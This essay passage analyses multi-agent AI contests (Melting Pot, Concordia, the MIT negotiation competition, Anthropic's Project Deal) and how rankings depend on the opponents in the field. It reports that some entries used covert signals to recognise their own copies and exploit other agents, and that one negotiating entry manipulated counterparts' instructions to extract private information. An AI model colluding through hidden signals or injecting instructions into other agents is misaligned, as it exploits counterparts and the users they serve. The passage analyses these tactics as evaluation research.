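The 2023 Melting Pot contest applied the same idea to larger groups. Melting Pot is a collection of simulated games in which agents can gain by cooperating but also have an incentive to act selfishly. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues organised the contest, which used four of these games, and describe it in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024). The table shows the background agents that entrants could practise against, from the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*.

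| Game | Players | What agents do | Background agents in the public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river | Altruists, free riders, turn-takers and reciprocators |
| Prisoner's dilemma arena | 8 | Collect resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting, then meet another player | Unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and agents that retaliate for good after one to three defections |
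| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if their colour is common | Agents that plant red berries or green ones |
| Territory | 9 | Claim walls, and sometimes shoot other players out of the game | Aggressors and agents that do nothing |

To build each background agent, the organisers decided how it should behave, trained it with rewards for that behaviour, and watched it play 10 to 30 games with other agents to check that it behaved as intended. When one reward wasn't enough, they trained several behaviours and wrote a short script to switch between them. One agent in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only when others are cleaning.

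A scenario combines a game, a background population and a number of focal agents. The contest had three phases.

1. In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios, 12 in visitor mode and 10 in resident mode.
2. In a ten-day practice phase, 23 teams received scores on 12 held-out scenarios, which the organisers had kept from them, and could still revise their agents.
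3. In the final phase, each of the 23 teams chose up to three of its earlier submissions. The organisers ran most of them 80 times on each of 51 held-out scenarios and counted each team's best submission.

The organisers scaled the scores so that their best baseline agent got 1.0. Eight teams scored above 1.0 in each phase, though not necessarily the same eight.

The final test's 51 scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios. This made the test slightly less independent, because teams had already adjusted their agents to almost a quarter of it. Choosing each team's best submission by its final score also favoured teams that made three submissions, because they had more chances of a lucky score, just as providers on Chatbot Arena benefited from testing several variants. With 80 runs per scenario, the gain from luck was probably small.

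### How the winner played

The winning team wrote a separate set of fixed rules for each game. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others pick apples. The organisers had hidden only the other players. Every entrant knew the four games, so a team could prepare for them in detail without building an agent that would be useful in any other game.

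The winner's agents could also recognise one another. In Territory, each begins with a set sequence of turns and shots, and treats as a stranger any neighbour that doesn't do the same. The agents then try to get strangers within shooting range. At least three of the top six teams used a signal like this in at least one game. The Southampton team had used a similar password in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, but it had to submit many programs to benefit from it, whereas in a contest with resident mode the organisers supply the copies.

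The contest was meant to reward agents for working well with copies of themselves as well as with strangers, so recognising copies isn't necessarily cheating. But some teams used this recognition against the strangers. The appendix describes a Clean Up scenario in which the background agents start cleaning once they see a focal agent clean. The focal agents line up to identify one another, get the background agents to start cleaning, and then spend all their time eating apples.

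Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the average return of the focal agents. To align the ranking with the definition, they chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare. An agent could still score well in these scenarios by exploiting the others.

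Some of the public scenarios offered little reason to cooperate with strangers. In the four Territory scenarios, every background agent was either an aggressor or did nothing. One of the top six teams concluded that agents in this game "should be extremely aggressive", which was sensible given those four scenarios. The held-out scenarios came from the same distribution, with variations such as a different number of visitors.

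To check whether unusual games had distorted the ranking, the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of the runs. The teams stayed in the same order, although their scores were closer together. This is good evidence that a few lucky games did not decide the result. The check kept all 51 scenarios, so it doesn't test whether the choice of scenarios affected the ranking.

### Were the top entries good at cooperating?

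In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to find out which abilities the scores reflected. All five researchers had also co-written the organisers' report, so they were partly criticising their own contest.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demanded, from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues removed three duplicates and kept only the labels that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, acting under time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor.

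For each entry, they then estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a "base chance" $\rho$, which stands for general competence. If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise, the entry's predicted score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big].$$

A scenario with no demands therefore has a predicted score of $\rho^7$, and each demand replaces one $\rho$ with the corresponding ability. A modest difference in $\rho$ makes a large difference to the score because of the seventh power. The table applies the formula to the published estimates for one entry each from Teams 1 and 10. Team 1's entries were among the higher scorers.

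| | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Predicted score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Predicted score if only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Team 1's entry has almost twice the predicted score of Team 10's when a scenario involves none of the seven demands, but almost no advantage when it requires reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found more widely that higher-scoring entries were predicted to do better without these demands, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. They suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, and cite the winner's hard-coded rules as further evidence.

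The pattern is suggestive, but the base chance doesn't cleanly measure performance without cooperation. Besides the duplicates, the researchers dropped six labels because they weren't associated with lower scores. The model therefore counts a scenario that demanded only one of those six kinds of cooperation as demanding none, so a high base chance could partly reflect skill at the six. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped labels might represent important abilities. They also warn that their estimates of some abilities are imprecise because few scenarios test them.

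The model doesn't separate the four games either. If the scenarios without the seven demands came mostly from one game, a team that had written good rules for that game would appear to have a high base chance. This would still be a problem for the contest, but a different one from a lack of cooperation, because the score would reflect preparation for a particular game.

### The Concordia Contest

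The Concordia Contest, held for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, moved the format to agents that use language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

The agents acted in five simulated settings. They agreed on a pub with friends, haggled over fruit, negotiated an alliance between two villages, decided whether to join a strike, and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. Agents described their intended actions in words, a program called the game master determined what happened, and a language model scored the outcome.

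Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the scaffolding, the code that decides what the model reads and how the agent uses its answers. This prevented teams with more money from winning with a better model. But the contest compared ways of using one small model from 2024, so its scores are poor evidence about current agents.

During a two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios in resident and visitor modes. Most of the background agents were open to cooperation in some form, but the organisers added some that were not, to see whether entrants' agents would adapt.

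Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. The highest score may require more help than the background agents would ever give, so this doesn't mean that agents achieved 43 per cent of what they could have. The standard error was only 0.005 because there were many runs. But the average score varied widely between the 14 scenarios, coming close to 0.9 in one of them, so a different set of scenarios could have produced quite a different overall average.

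The organisers included a baseline called the rational agent. Only five entries scored significantly higher than it, and most scored about the same or significantly lower.

Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggled most where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Before the contest began, they labelled each setting with the abilities it required, so they could not choose labels to fit the results. But they labelled every setting except haggling as requiring persuasion, so the estimated effect of persuasion may largely reflect the difference between haggling and the other settings.

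### A different winner in the final

The organisers ranked the entries by Elo rating, because random variations in the settings made raw scores hard to compare. Elo compares entries with one another, so the results again depended partly on who entered. The top five and the rational agent then played one another in a final.

| Agent | Place in first stage, of 26 | First-stage rating | Place in final, of 6 | Final rating |
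|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |

MegaMind went from 24 Elo points ahead of cgcal to 128 behind. A 24-point lead gives MegaMind a predicted win rate of only 53 per cent, so cgcal's fourth place could easily have been a little higher or lower. A 128-point lead gives cgcal a predicted win rate of 68 per cent. Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings, and they note that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are close.

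The choice of rating method can't explain the reversal. Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents in both stages using three voting rules. Under all three, MegaMind came first or tied for first in the first stage, and cgcal won the final. However, the voting rules put MegaMind fourth in the final, ahead of the baseline, rather than last. We can therefore be fairly confident that MegaMind did worse against the other finalists than against the organisers' agents, but not that it did worse than the baseline.

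The agents' designs may explain the change. MegaMind uses what has happened so far to pick one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. That may work well against background agents with one clear trait, such as stubbornness, but less well against agents that also adapt. cgcal was instead designed to look for common ground between the other agents while also considering its own profit. Nobody has tested this explanation, and chance or a difference between the scenarios in the two stages may account for some of the change.

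The first-stage ranking is more useful to someone who expects to meet agents like the organisers', and the final ranking is more useful to someone who expects to meet agents like the finalists, so neither is the single correct ranking. One more finalist might also have changed the winner, as in any small round robin.

### What held-out opponents prevent

Held-out opponents prevent entrants from writing rules for particular opponents' habits. Several Concordia participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues say teams may have fitted their agents to the public scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder. Organisers could tell these explanations apart by running a few fixed baseline agents on both sets of scenarios. If the baselines' scores fell as much as the entrants', the held-out scenarios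 were probably harder. A larger fall for the entrants would suggest that teams had fitted their agents to the public ones.

Keeping opponents secret only partly stops entrants from preparing for the kind of opponent the organisers tend to build. The Hanabi entrants made a reasonable guess about their opponents from one of the organisers' earlier studies. Melting Pot entrants had 22 public examples, drawn from the same distribution as the final opponents. An agent tuned to opponents that retaliate after one, two or three defections will probably cope with a hidden one that retaliates after four, but it might not cope with a person who forgives the first offence and then holds a grudge over something else.

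Keeping opponents secret also doesn't protect against rules written for a known game, or against agents that recognise their own copies. To address the first problem, organisers could hold out whole games as well as opponents. The Concordia organisers partly did this by changing the time, place and number of players, but they kept the same five settings. To discourage agents from using passwords to recognise their copies, organisers could fill the resident majority with other teams' agents, although the results would then depend again on who entered. Such signals didn't always help, as two Concordia entries that tried to detect copies or likely colluders came 20th and 23rd.

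The number of hidden scenarios also affects how reliably a competition ranks its entries. Suppose one entry's advantage over another varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the scenarios are a random sample of those that matter, the average advantage has a standard error of 0.04 over 14 scenarios and 0.02 over 51. Running the same scenarios more often doesn't reduce these errors, so an entry that leads by 0.03 after thousands of runs on 14 scenarios might lose on another 14.

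### Who decides what is typical

The definition of cooperative intelligence in the Melting Pot contest makes the organisers' influence explicit. If $\bar R(F\mid S)$ is the average return of entry $F$'s agents in scenario $S$, and $P$ is a probability distribution over scenarios, the entry's cooperative intelligence is

$$CI(F)=\int \bar R(F\mid S)\,dP(S).$$

In an open round robin, the entrants determine the weights in the corresponding sum. Here the organisers set the weights by choosing $P$. Trivedi and colleagues say only that the scenarios should be interesting for research on cooperation. Nobody measured how often people or deployed agents behave like free riders, aggressors or reciprocators. The Concordia organisers likewise based their background agents on intuition about common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

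The organisers also have to decide what counts as cooperating. In Concordia's strike scenario, workers who join the strike count as cooperating and those who keep working count as defecting. That is a natural way to describe the workers' shared problem, but the boss, who is also a character, would probably describe it differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page lists "establish consensus on metrics for cooperation" as one of the contest's aims, which implies there was no consensus at the time.

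The organisers' influence on the results is easier to examine than the entrants'. Organisers can publish the list of background agents, explain why they included each one, and rerun the test with different weights. An open field comes with no such explanations. But entrants tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single group of organisers may leave out the same kind of behaviour every time. Many of the same people organised the Melting Pot and Concordia contests, so the second was not an independent check on the first group's judgement.

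Organisers can widen the range of opponents by asking several groups to build them, or by adding unchanged entries from earlier competitions. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they tested language models against human-written programs for RobotRumble and Core War. Old entries give every new agent the same opponents, and they include strategies that the current organisers might not have thought of. But reusing them also repeats the gaps and duplicates in the earlier field, and new entrants can study any old entries that are public.

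Organisers can also hold both kinds of test, as Concordia did, and report the two rankings separately. Smith and colleagues combined the results of both stages into one Elo rating for the six finalists, which ranks MegaMind fifth. A reader who saw only that rating would think MegaMind was a weak finalist and wouldn't learn that it had outscored every other entry against the organisers' agents.

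## Do entrants resemble the counterparts an agent meets in use?

There is little direct evidence that entrants resemble the counterparts an agent meets in use. The obvious test would be to pair a competition's entries with the people and systems they would meet in use, then compare the resulting ranking with the competition's. The organisers of a large negotiation competition at MIT in 2025 ran a narrower test of whether people and language models rate negotiations similarly. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people and language models bargain differently, and that one model can behave quite differently from another.

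### How the MIT competition worked

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. Entrants wrote prompts, which are instructions for a language model, so they didn't need to code. The organisers recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries through LinkedIn, university mailing lists and negotiation courses. About 31 per cent reported considerable or extensive negotiation experience, and 25 per cent reported little or none. At least one entrant came from Pactum, a company that sells negotiating agents, and later wrote about the event in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*.

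The competition had four stages.

1. In a practice environment, entrants wrote several prompts and watched the resulting agents bargain with one another over a used lamp.
2. In the preliminary round, 254 entries bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants had not seen this scenario beforehand.
3. Entrants learned how their agents had done and could revise their prompts. They had five days in an improved practice environment, which added a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant.
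4. In the final round, 197 entries negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract.

Every entry met every other entry twice in each scenario, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In the two price negotiations, one side's gain was the other's loss. The contract negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues they cared about less. An agent that reached no deal scored zero in a price negotiation and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in a contract negotiation.

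The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value the two sides created, the impression they made on their counterparts, and the number of messages they used. The counterparts, also language models, rated that impression using a standard questionnaire on topics such as fairness and the relationship.

Every entry ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which the organisers chose because it was fast and cheap and followed instructions closely. They added an instruction before each entrant's prompt telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation.

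Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the round robin made the comparison fair, because no agent's success depended on meeting an unusually strong or weak subset of opponents. They are right about comparisons within the competition, but the round robin doesn't help a user whose counterparts are unlike the 197 entries.

### Warmth, dominance and deals

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores largely matched the model's.

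The table shows how much an agent's average result changed with ten more points of warmth or dominance. Figures in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table price (dollars) | +1.2 | −1.2 | (−0.2) | (+0.1) |
| Chair price (dollars) | +0.6 | (−0.2) | +0.6 | +0.8 |
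| Employment contract (points) | +22 | −7 | (+5) | +6 |
| Rental contract (points) | +45 | −18 | (−3) | (+2) |

Warmer agents earned more in all four negotiations because they reached more deals. In the deals they did reach, they tended to claim less.

Let $d$ be the share of negotiations that end in a deal, $v$ the average value of a deal to the agent, and $b$ what the agent gets without one. Its average result is $S=dv+(1-d)b$, and small changes in $d$ and $v$ change it by about

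$$\Delta S\approx (v-b)\,\Delta d+d\,\Delta v.$$

In the rental negotiation, agents reached a deal 63 per cent of the time, and the published averages imply that a deal was worth about 2,700 points. An agent that was ten points warmer scored 18 points less per deal, or about 11 less per negotiation. It still gained 45 points overall, so the extra deals must have added about 56, which requires a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the deal rate. If warmth raised the deal rate by less than about 0.5 percentage points with the counterparts an agent meets in use, the warmer agent would score lower than the colder one.

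Warm agents' lower value per deal may be partly a selection effect. They may close difficult negotiations that cold agents would lose, and those deals probably have worse terms. Warmth could therefore reduce the value of an ordinary deal by less than the difference shown in the table.

The evidence on dominance is less consistent. Dominance clearly helped agents claim value in the chair and employment negotiations, but not in the other two. Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominant agents tended to cause impasses, but dominance had no statistically clear effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations, although dominant agents did have longer conversations.

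Warmth and dominance together account for about a quarter of the variation between agents' average scores in the rental negotiations. They account for less than 1 per cent of the variation between individual negotiations, but most of that variation is unrelated to which agent is playing. The substantial association with average scores may not all be due to warmth itself, because entrants who chose to make their prompts warm may also have written better prompts in other ways.

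In the rental negotiation, the counterpart's warmth mattered more to an agent's result than the agent's own. Ten more points of warmth in the counterpart were associated with 65 more points for the agent, compared with 46 for ten more points of the agent's own warmth. These estimates assume that the two effects add, so that a warm counterpart helps every agent equally. They therefore can't show whether an agent's warmth helps more against some counterparts than others. If it does, agents could rank differently against a different set of entrants.

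According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner's prompt told the model to prepare systematically before each negotiation by working out its objectives, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. One of the entries that claimed the most value instead manipulated the instructions its counterparts were following. Counterparts rated it poorly, which lowered its overall ranking.

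### What the human ratings show

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether language models rate negotiations as people do. They took transcripts from another study, in which people had negotiated with other people or with AI agents and then rated the experience. They asked a language model to read each transcript and fill in the same questionnaire from the person's point of view. Across 228 cases, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with the people's own.

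The researchers think this suggests that their findings generalise to negotiations between people and between people and AI agents. But the model rated conversations that had already taken place, so the check doesn't show whether a person would have made the same offers as a language model, accepted the same deals or walked away at the same point. Even for ratings, a correlation of 0.576 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

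People and language models could agree on which agent is more pleasant and still produce different rankings. Suppose both prefer a warm agent to a firm one, but people are more willing to make a deal with an agent they dislike. Suppose also that an agent again gets 500 points if it makes no deal.

| | Firm agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points per deal | 2,800 | 2,700 |
| Deal rate with language models | 60% | 68% |
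| Average score with language models | 1,880 | 1,996 |
| Deal rate with people | 66% | 68% |
| Average score with people | 2,018 | 1,996 |

The warm agent wins against language models and the firm agent wins against people, although neither group has changed its opinion of either agent.

The competition's own ratings mostly depended on whether there had been a deal. When there had, the counterpart's rating was nearly always close to 5.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 to 0.26 depending on the scenario, compared with 1.06 to 1.65 across all negotiations. This is another reason for caution about the correlation. If the 228 human cases also included failed negotiations, some of the correlation may reflect only that people and language models both prefer a deal to none.

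*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games, with each group playing separately. People and language models earned similar totals, but their trading strategies differed, and the models were more conservative. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, many of which the other players rejected. Two groups with similar earnings can therefore consist of quite different counterparts, though the results don't show how an agent from one group would do in another.

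*LLM Rationalis?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reports that people adapted smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about their opponent. Four language models instead anchored at the extremes of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining power. This seems to conflict with the conservative trading that Qian and colleagues observed, though the games were different. In both studies people and models bargained differently, but neither provides a simple correction organisers could apply to a ranking.

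### Different models behind the counterparts

Each negotiation at MIT was between two copies of GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. This made it easier to attribute the results to the prompts, as in the Concordia Contest, where every entry also ran on one model. But any habit of the model affected every negotiation. If GPT-4o-mini is unusually willing to agree with polite counterparts, for example, warm entries had an advantage that they might not have against another model. The instruction to forget everything about negotiation also made the counterparts less like ordinary deployed agents.

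Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same auction with two models. Each bidder did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to it, whatever the others bid. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one of 30. The difference had little effect here because the second model's bids were close to the true value and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. In a market with different rules, the same difference could cost one side money.

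Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long market at its San Francisco office, where agents running on its Claude models traded real goods for employees. Agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic figures reported in VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Some tests mixed agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 with agents running on a smaller, weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the Opus agents completed about two more deals, sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less.

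An average deal was worth about $22, so these price differences are around 12 per cent. Anthropic calls the project a pilot, and the traders were colleagues at one company, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The results still suggest that how well an agent does depends on whether its counterparts use a stronger or weaker model. The MIT competition couldn't measure this because it used only one model.

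### Skill and stakes

About a third of the MIT entrants in the preliminary round did not enter the final, and the share with considerable or extensive negotiation experience rose from 31 per cent to 37 per cent between the two rounds. A user's counterparts might be more skilled than these entrants, if they are professional buyers, or much less skilled, if they are consumers selling furniture.

Counterparts in use may also have different goals from entrants. Entrants at MIT wrote prompts to do well on four criteria. For Project Deal, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. Someone selling to a colleague may prefer a friendly agent to one that gets the highest price. The friendly agent would be an easy opponent in a competition, even though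 it does what its user asked.

The prizes at MIT were public recognition, access to a training programme and free admission to a conference. Project Deal gave each participant a budget of $100. By contrast, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier contracts with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*. A supplier can consult a manager or a lawyer before accepting, and having time to check the terms may lead it to reject a deal that the agent's arguments made look attractive. None of these studies measures how much such precautions change the results.

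### Repeated contact

Every negotiation in the MIT competition was a single encounter, whereas a retailer usually deals with the same suppliers repeatedly. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that an agent's warmth might matter more, or differently, when its counterparts remember it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how the expected length of contact can affect a language model's behaviour. In one of the paper's games, two agents bid for a resource and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium, and each gets half the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but makes a profit of 0.9.

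Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. In another version of the prompt, the researchers told agents to maximise their profit over ten rounds, explained that both would benefit from bidding less, and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. These agents settled on low bids.

The longer horizon alone did not have this effect. When the prompt mentioned several rounds but didn't explain how to cooperate, the agents changed their actions slowly and the outcome depended on where they started. The experiment therefore shows that language models can follow a cooperative strategy in repeated dealings, but gives much weaker evidence that they will find one themselves. Yao and colleagues also found that when the prompt left out the number of rounds, behaviour was unstable and depended heavily on the model. An entry's score in single encounters is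 a poor guide to its performance with counterparts it deals with repeatedly.

### The ability to walk away

Agents in the MIT competition could refuse a deal, and they knew what they would get without one, such as the price a used-furniture store would pay. According to MIT Sloan, other agents often ended negotiations with an entry whose prompt called for ruthless tactics. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

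This would affect the ranking, because warm agents did well by reaching more deals. If a small supplier has to sell to a large retailer at almost any price, warmth from the retailer's agent can add few deals and may only reduce what it gets from each one. A retailer that wants to keep its suppliers might still be better off with the warm agent, but that agent would no longer earn more in a single negotiation.

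Language models may also be slow to give way when they have less bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted to differences in bargaining power, but the models did not. An agent that holds firm might therefore reach an impasse with a language model where a person would accept the agent's terms.

In a marketplace, a counterpart can also avoid an agent by dealing with someone else. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, developed at Microsoft, in which assistants representing customers deal with agents representing businesses. All the models tested had a strong bias towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. The models came close to the best possible outcome for the market when search conditions were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew.

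A round robin removes this kind of competition for attention, because the organisers guarantee that every pair of entries will meet. In a marketplace, the share of dealings that agent $i$ has with counterpart $j$ also depends on $i$. If $q_{ij}$ is the number of dealings between them and $u_{ij}$ is the average gain to $i$, the agent's total gain is

$$T_i=\sum_j q_{ij}\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that gains 20 points per deal but responds too late for most customers may earn fewer points in total than one that gains 10 points per deal and always responds first. At MIT, the efficiency score counted messages instead of seconds, so an agent could think for a long time before each message without penalty. The winner's careful preparation might be a handicap in a market like Microsoft's if it delays the first proposal.

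### Hostile counterparts

Some counterparts try to exploit an agent's weaknesses instead of reaching an ordinary deal. They may be much more or less common in a competition than in use, and even a small difference can matter.

Suppose agent A gains 30 points from an honest counterpart but loses 100 to one that manipulates it, while agent B gains 27 points from either. In a competition where one of 196 opponents is manipulative, A averages 29.3 points and finishes ahead of B. B does better if more than about 2.3 per cent of counterparts are manipulative. An attacker who discovers A's weakness can seek A out repeatedly, so manipulative counterparts may make up a larger share of those A meets after it goes into use.

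Walsh points out that people would probably recognise the successful MIT entry's request for private information as inappropriate. An agent that uses this tactic would therefore lose much of its advantage against people. The tactic is still a risk to a company whose own agent receives the request, even if the company never uses it, because it works against language models.

### Counterparts that change

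The competition took place in February 2025 with a model from 2024, and the paper appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. A company can replace the model behind a negotiating agent without changing its prompt, so the same supplier's agent may behave differently from one week to the next, whereas people usually change more gradually.

Entrants also changed their agents during the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the preliminary and final prompts of 157 people who entered both rounds. On average, the prompts became less warm and more dominant after entrants received feedback, even though warmth helped agents reach deals. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. If so, the final prompts may reflect how people prepare for a competition more than how they would instruct an agent that works for them.

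### Using a competition as a forecast

One view is that entries that win a competition are likely to do well in use. Vaccaro and colleagues come close to this view when they say that their findings generalise to negotiations with people. The main argument for it is that in both competitions and real negotiations, an agent has to make offers without knowing the other side's limits and decide whether a deal is better than its alternative. An agent that does this badly against 196 opponents is unlikely to do it well elsewhere.

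This argument is strongest for large differences between agents. An entry that reached a deal in only 9 per cent of the table negotiations probably has a fault that would also hurt its results with people. The argument is much less convincing for the order of the leading entries, which may depend on how often counterparts walk away or how they respond to a particular tone.

The forecast is more plausible for some users than for others. Someone who expects a single negotiation with another AI agent, with reasonable alternatives on both sides, will face conditions fairly close to those at MIT. Such negotiations may become more common, since Albayaydh and Zhao say that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard for delegation and negotiation between AI agents. A company whose suppliers are people should give the ranking much less weight. According to MIT Sloan, Vaccaro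 herself says that what works against AI agents differs from what works against people.

A trial could settle much of this question. Researchers could select entries from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and assign them at random to real counterparts, who would be free to accept or refuse. If the order stayed much the same, the competition would help predict how agents perform with that kind of counterpart. Human ratings of old transcripts can't replace such a trial.

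### Using a competition to discover strategies

Another view is that competitions are for finding strategies and weaknesses, so entrants don't have to resemble the counterparts an agent meets in use. Vaccaro and colleagues also make this case when they argue that unexpected strategies can emerge and succeed in a tournament. On this view, a competition needs entrants who try different things, even if agents like theirs are much rarer in use.

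The manipulative entry showed that agents running on GPT-4o-mini could be induced to reveal private information during a negotiation. That finding is equally important wherever the entry placed and however many users would attempt the same thing. The winner's method of preparing before each negotiation is a similar discovery, because other people can now test it on other models and with other counterparts.

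This view fits the evidence better than the claim that competitions forecast performance, but it supports more modest conclusions. A strategy that succeeds in a competition may not work in use, and only testing it there can show whether it does. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test AI-specific tactics systematically, and say they had too little data to compare the full range of possibilities. An agent may also be unsafe even if entrants find no weakness, since 197 people with a few days to practise could miss something that a determined attacker finds later.

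The field of entrants can also be too narrow to reveal some weaknesses. Every entry in the MIT competition ran on the same model, so weaknesses specific to other models could not appear. If organisers mainly want to find weaknesses, they should probably use several models and recruit people who are good at finding faults, even if this makes the entrants less like the counterparts an agent meets in ordinary use.

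### Entrants as future counterparts

A third possibility is that entrants are more like the counterparts an agent will meet in the future than today's users are. If companies adopt the designs that win competitions, an agent will eventually meet those designs in use. Companies could plausibly adopt designs from the MIT competition, because the researchers promised to publish all the prompts and transcripts, and an employee of a company that sells negotiating agents took part.

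But people can copy successful designs only if they can tell which ones succeed. According to VPN Central's summary, participants in Project Deal did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage. An individual with a few small deals may therefore have no reason to switch to a better agent. A company with thousands of contracts is more likely to notice a 12 per cent price difference, so the argument from copying is more convincing for large businesses than for consumers.

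Agents can also spread in a marketplace for reasons other than bargaining skill. If customers' agents accept the first proposal they receive, businesses will adopt fast agents. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that the default behaviour of language models could also become standard practice, because the rules for communication between agents don't regulate how they negotiate. In either case, the agents that spread may be quite different from the winners of a competition.

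Even if winning entries do spread, the full set of entrants predicts future counterparts poorly, because unsuccessful entries should become rarer. Organisers could give more weight to the entries they expect people to adopt, as in an ecological tournament, but they would have to guess how people choose. For the MIT competition, even the direction of the change is uncertain. Companies may make their agents warmer if they follow the researchers' findings, or colder if they react as the entrants did. By the researchers' estimates for the rental negotiation, a field 20 points warmer would raise an agent's average score by about 130 points, and one 20 points colder would lower it by as much.

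## How can a reader test whether a ranking depends on its field?

Anyone who has the payoff table can recalculate the ranking for other mixes of the same entries and find the smallest change in the field that would put a different entry first. The table can't show how the entries would do against opponents that nobody entered. To find that out, someone has to run new matches using the entries' code.

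### Removing entries and grouping near-clones

The easiest check is to remove one entry at a time and recalculate the averages. This check reveals the two kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament. The next table shows the results for the prisoner's dilemma field with shares of 20/20/60, treated as five entries that also play copies of themselves.

| Field | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit for tat |
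|---|---|---|---|
| All five entries | 24 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Without always-cooperate | – | 13 | 24.75 |
| Without always-defect | 30 | – | 30 |
| Without one tit for tat | 22.5 | 22 | 24.75 |
| Three tit for tats counted as one | 20 | 24.7 | 23 |

Tit for tat comes first or ties for first whichever entry we remove. But if we count its three copies as one entry, always-defect wins. Removing one entry at a time doesn't reveal this because at least two copies of tit for tat always remain. A reader should group near-identical entries and then remove whole groups.

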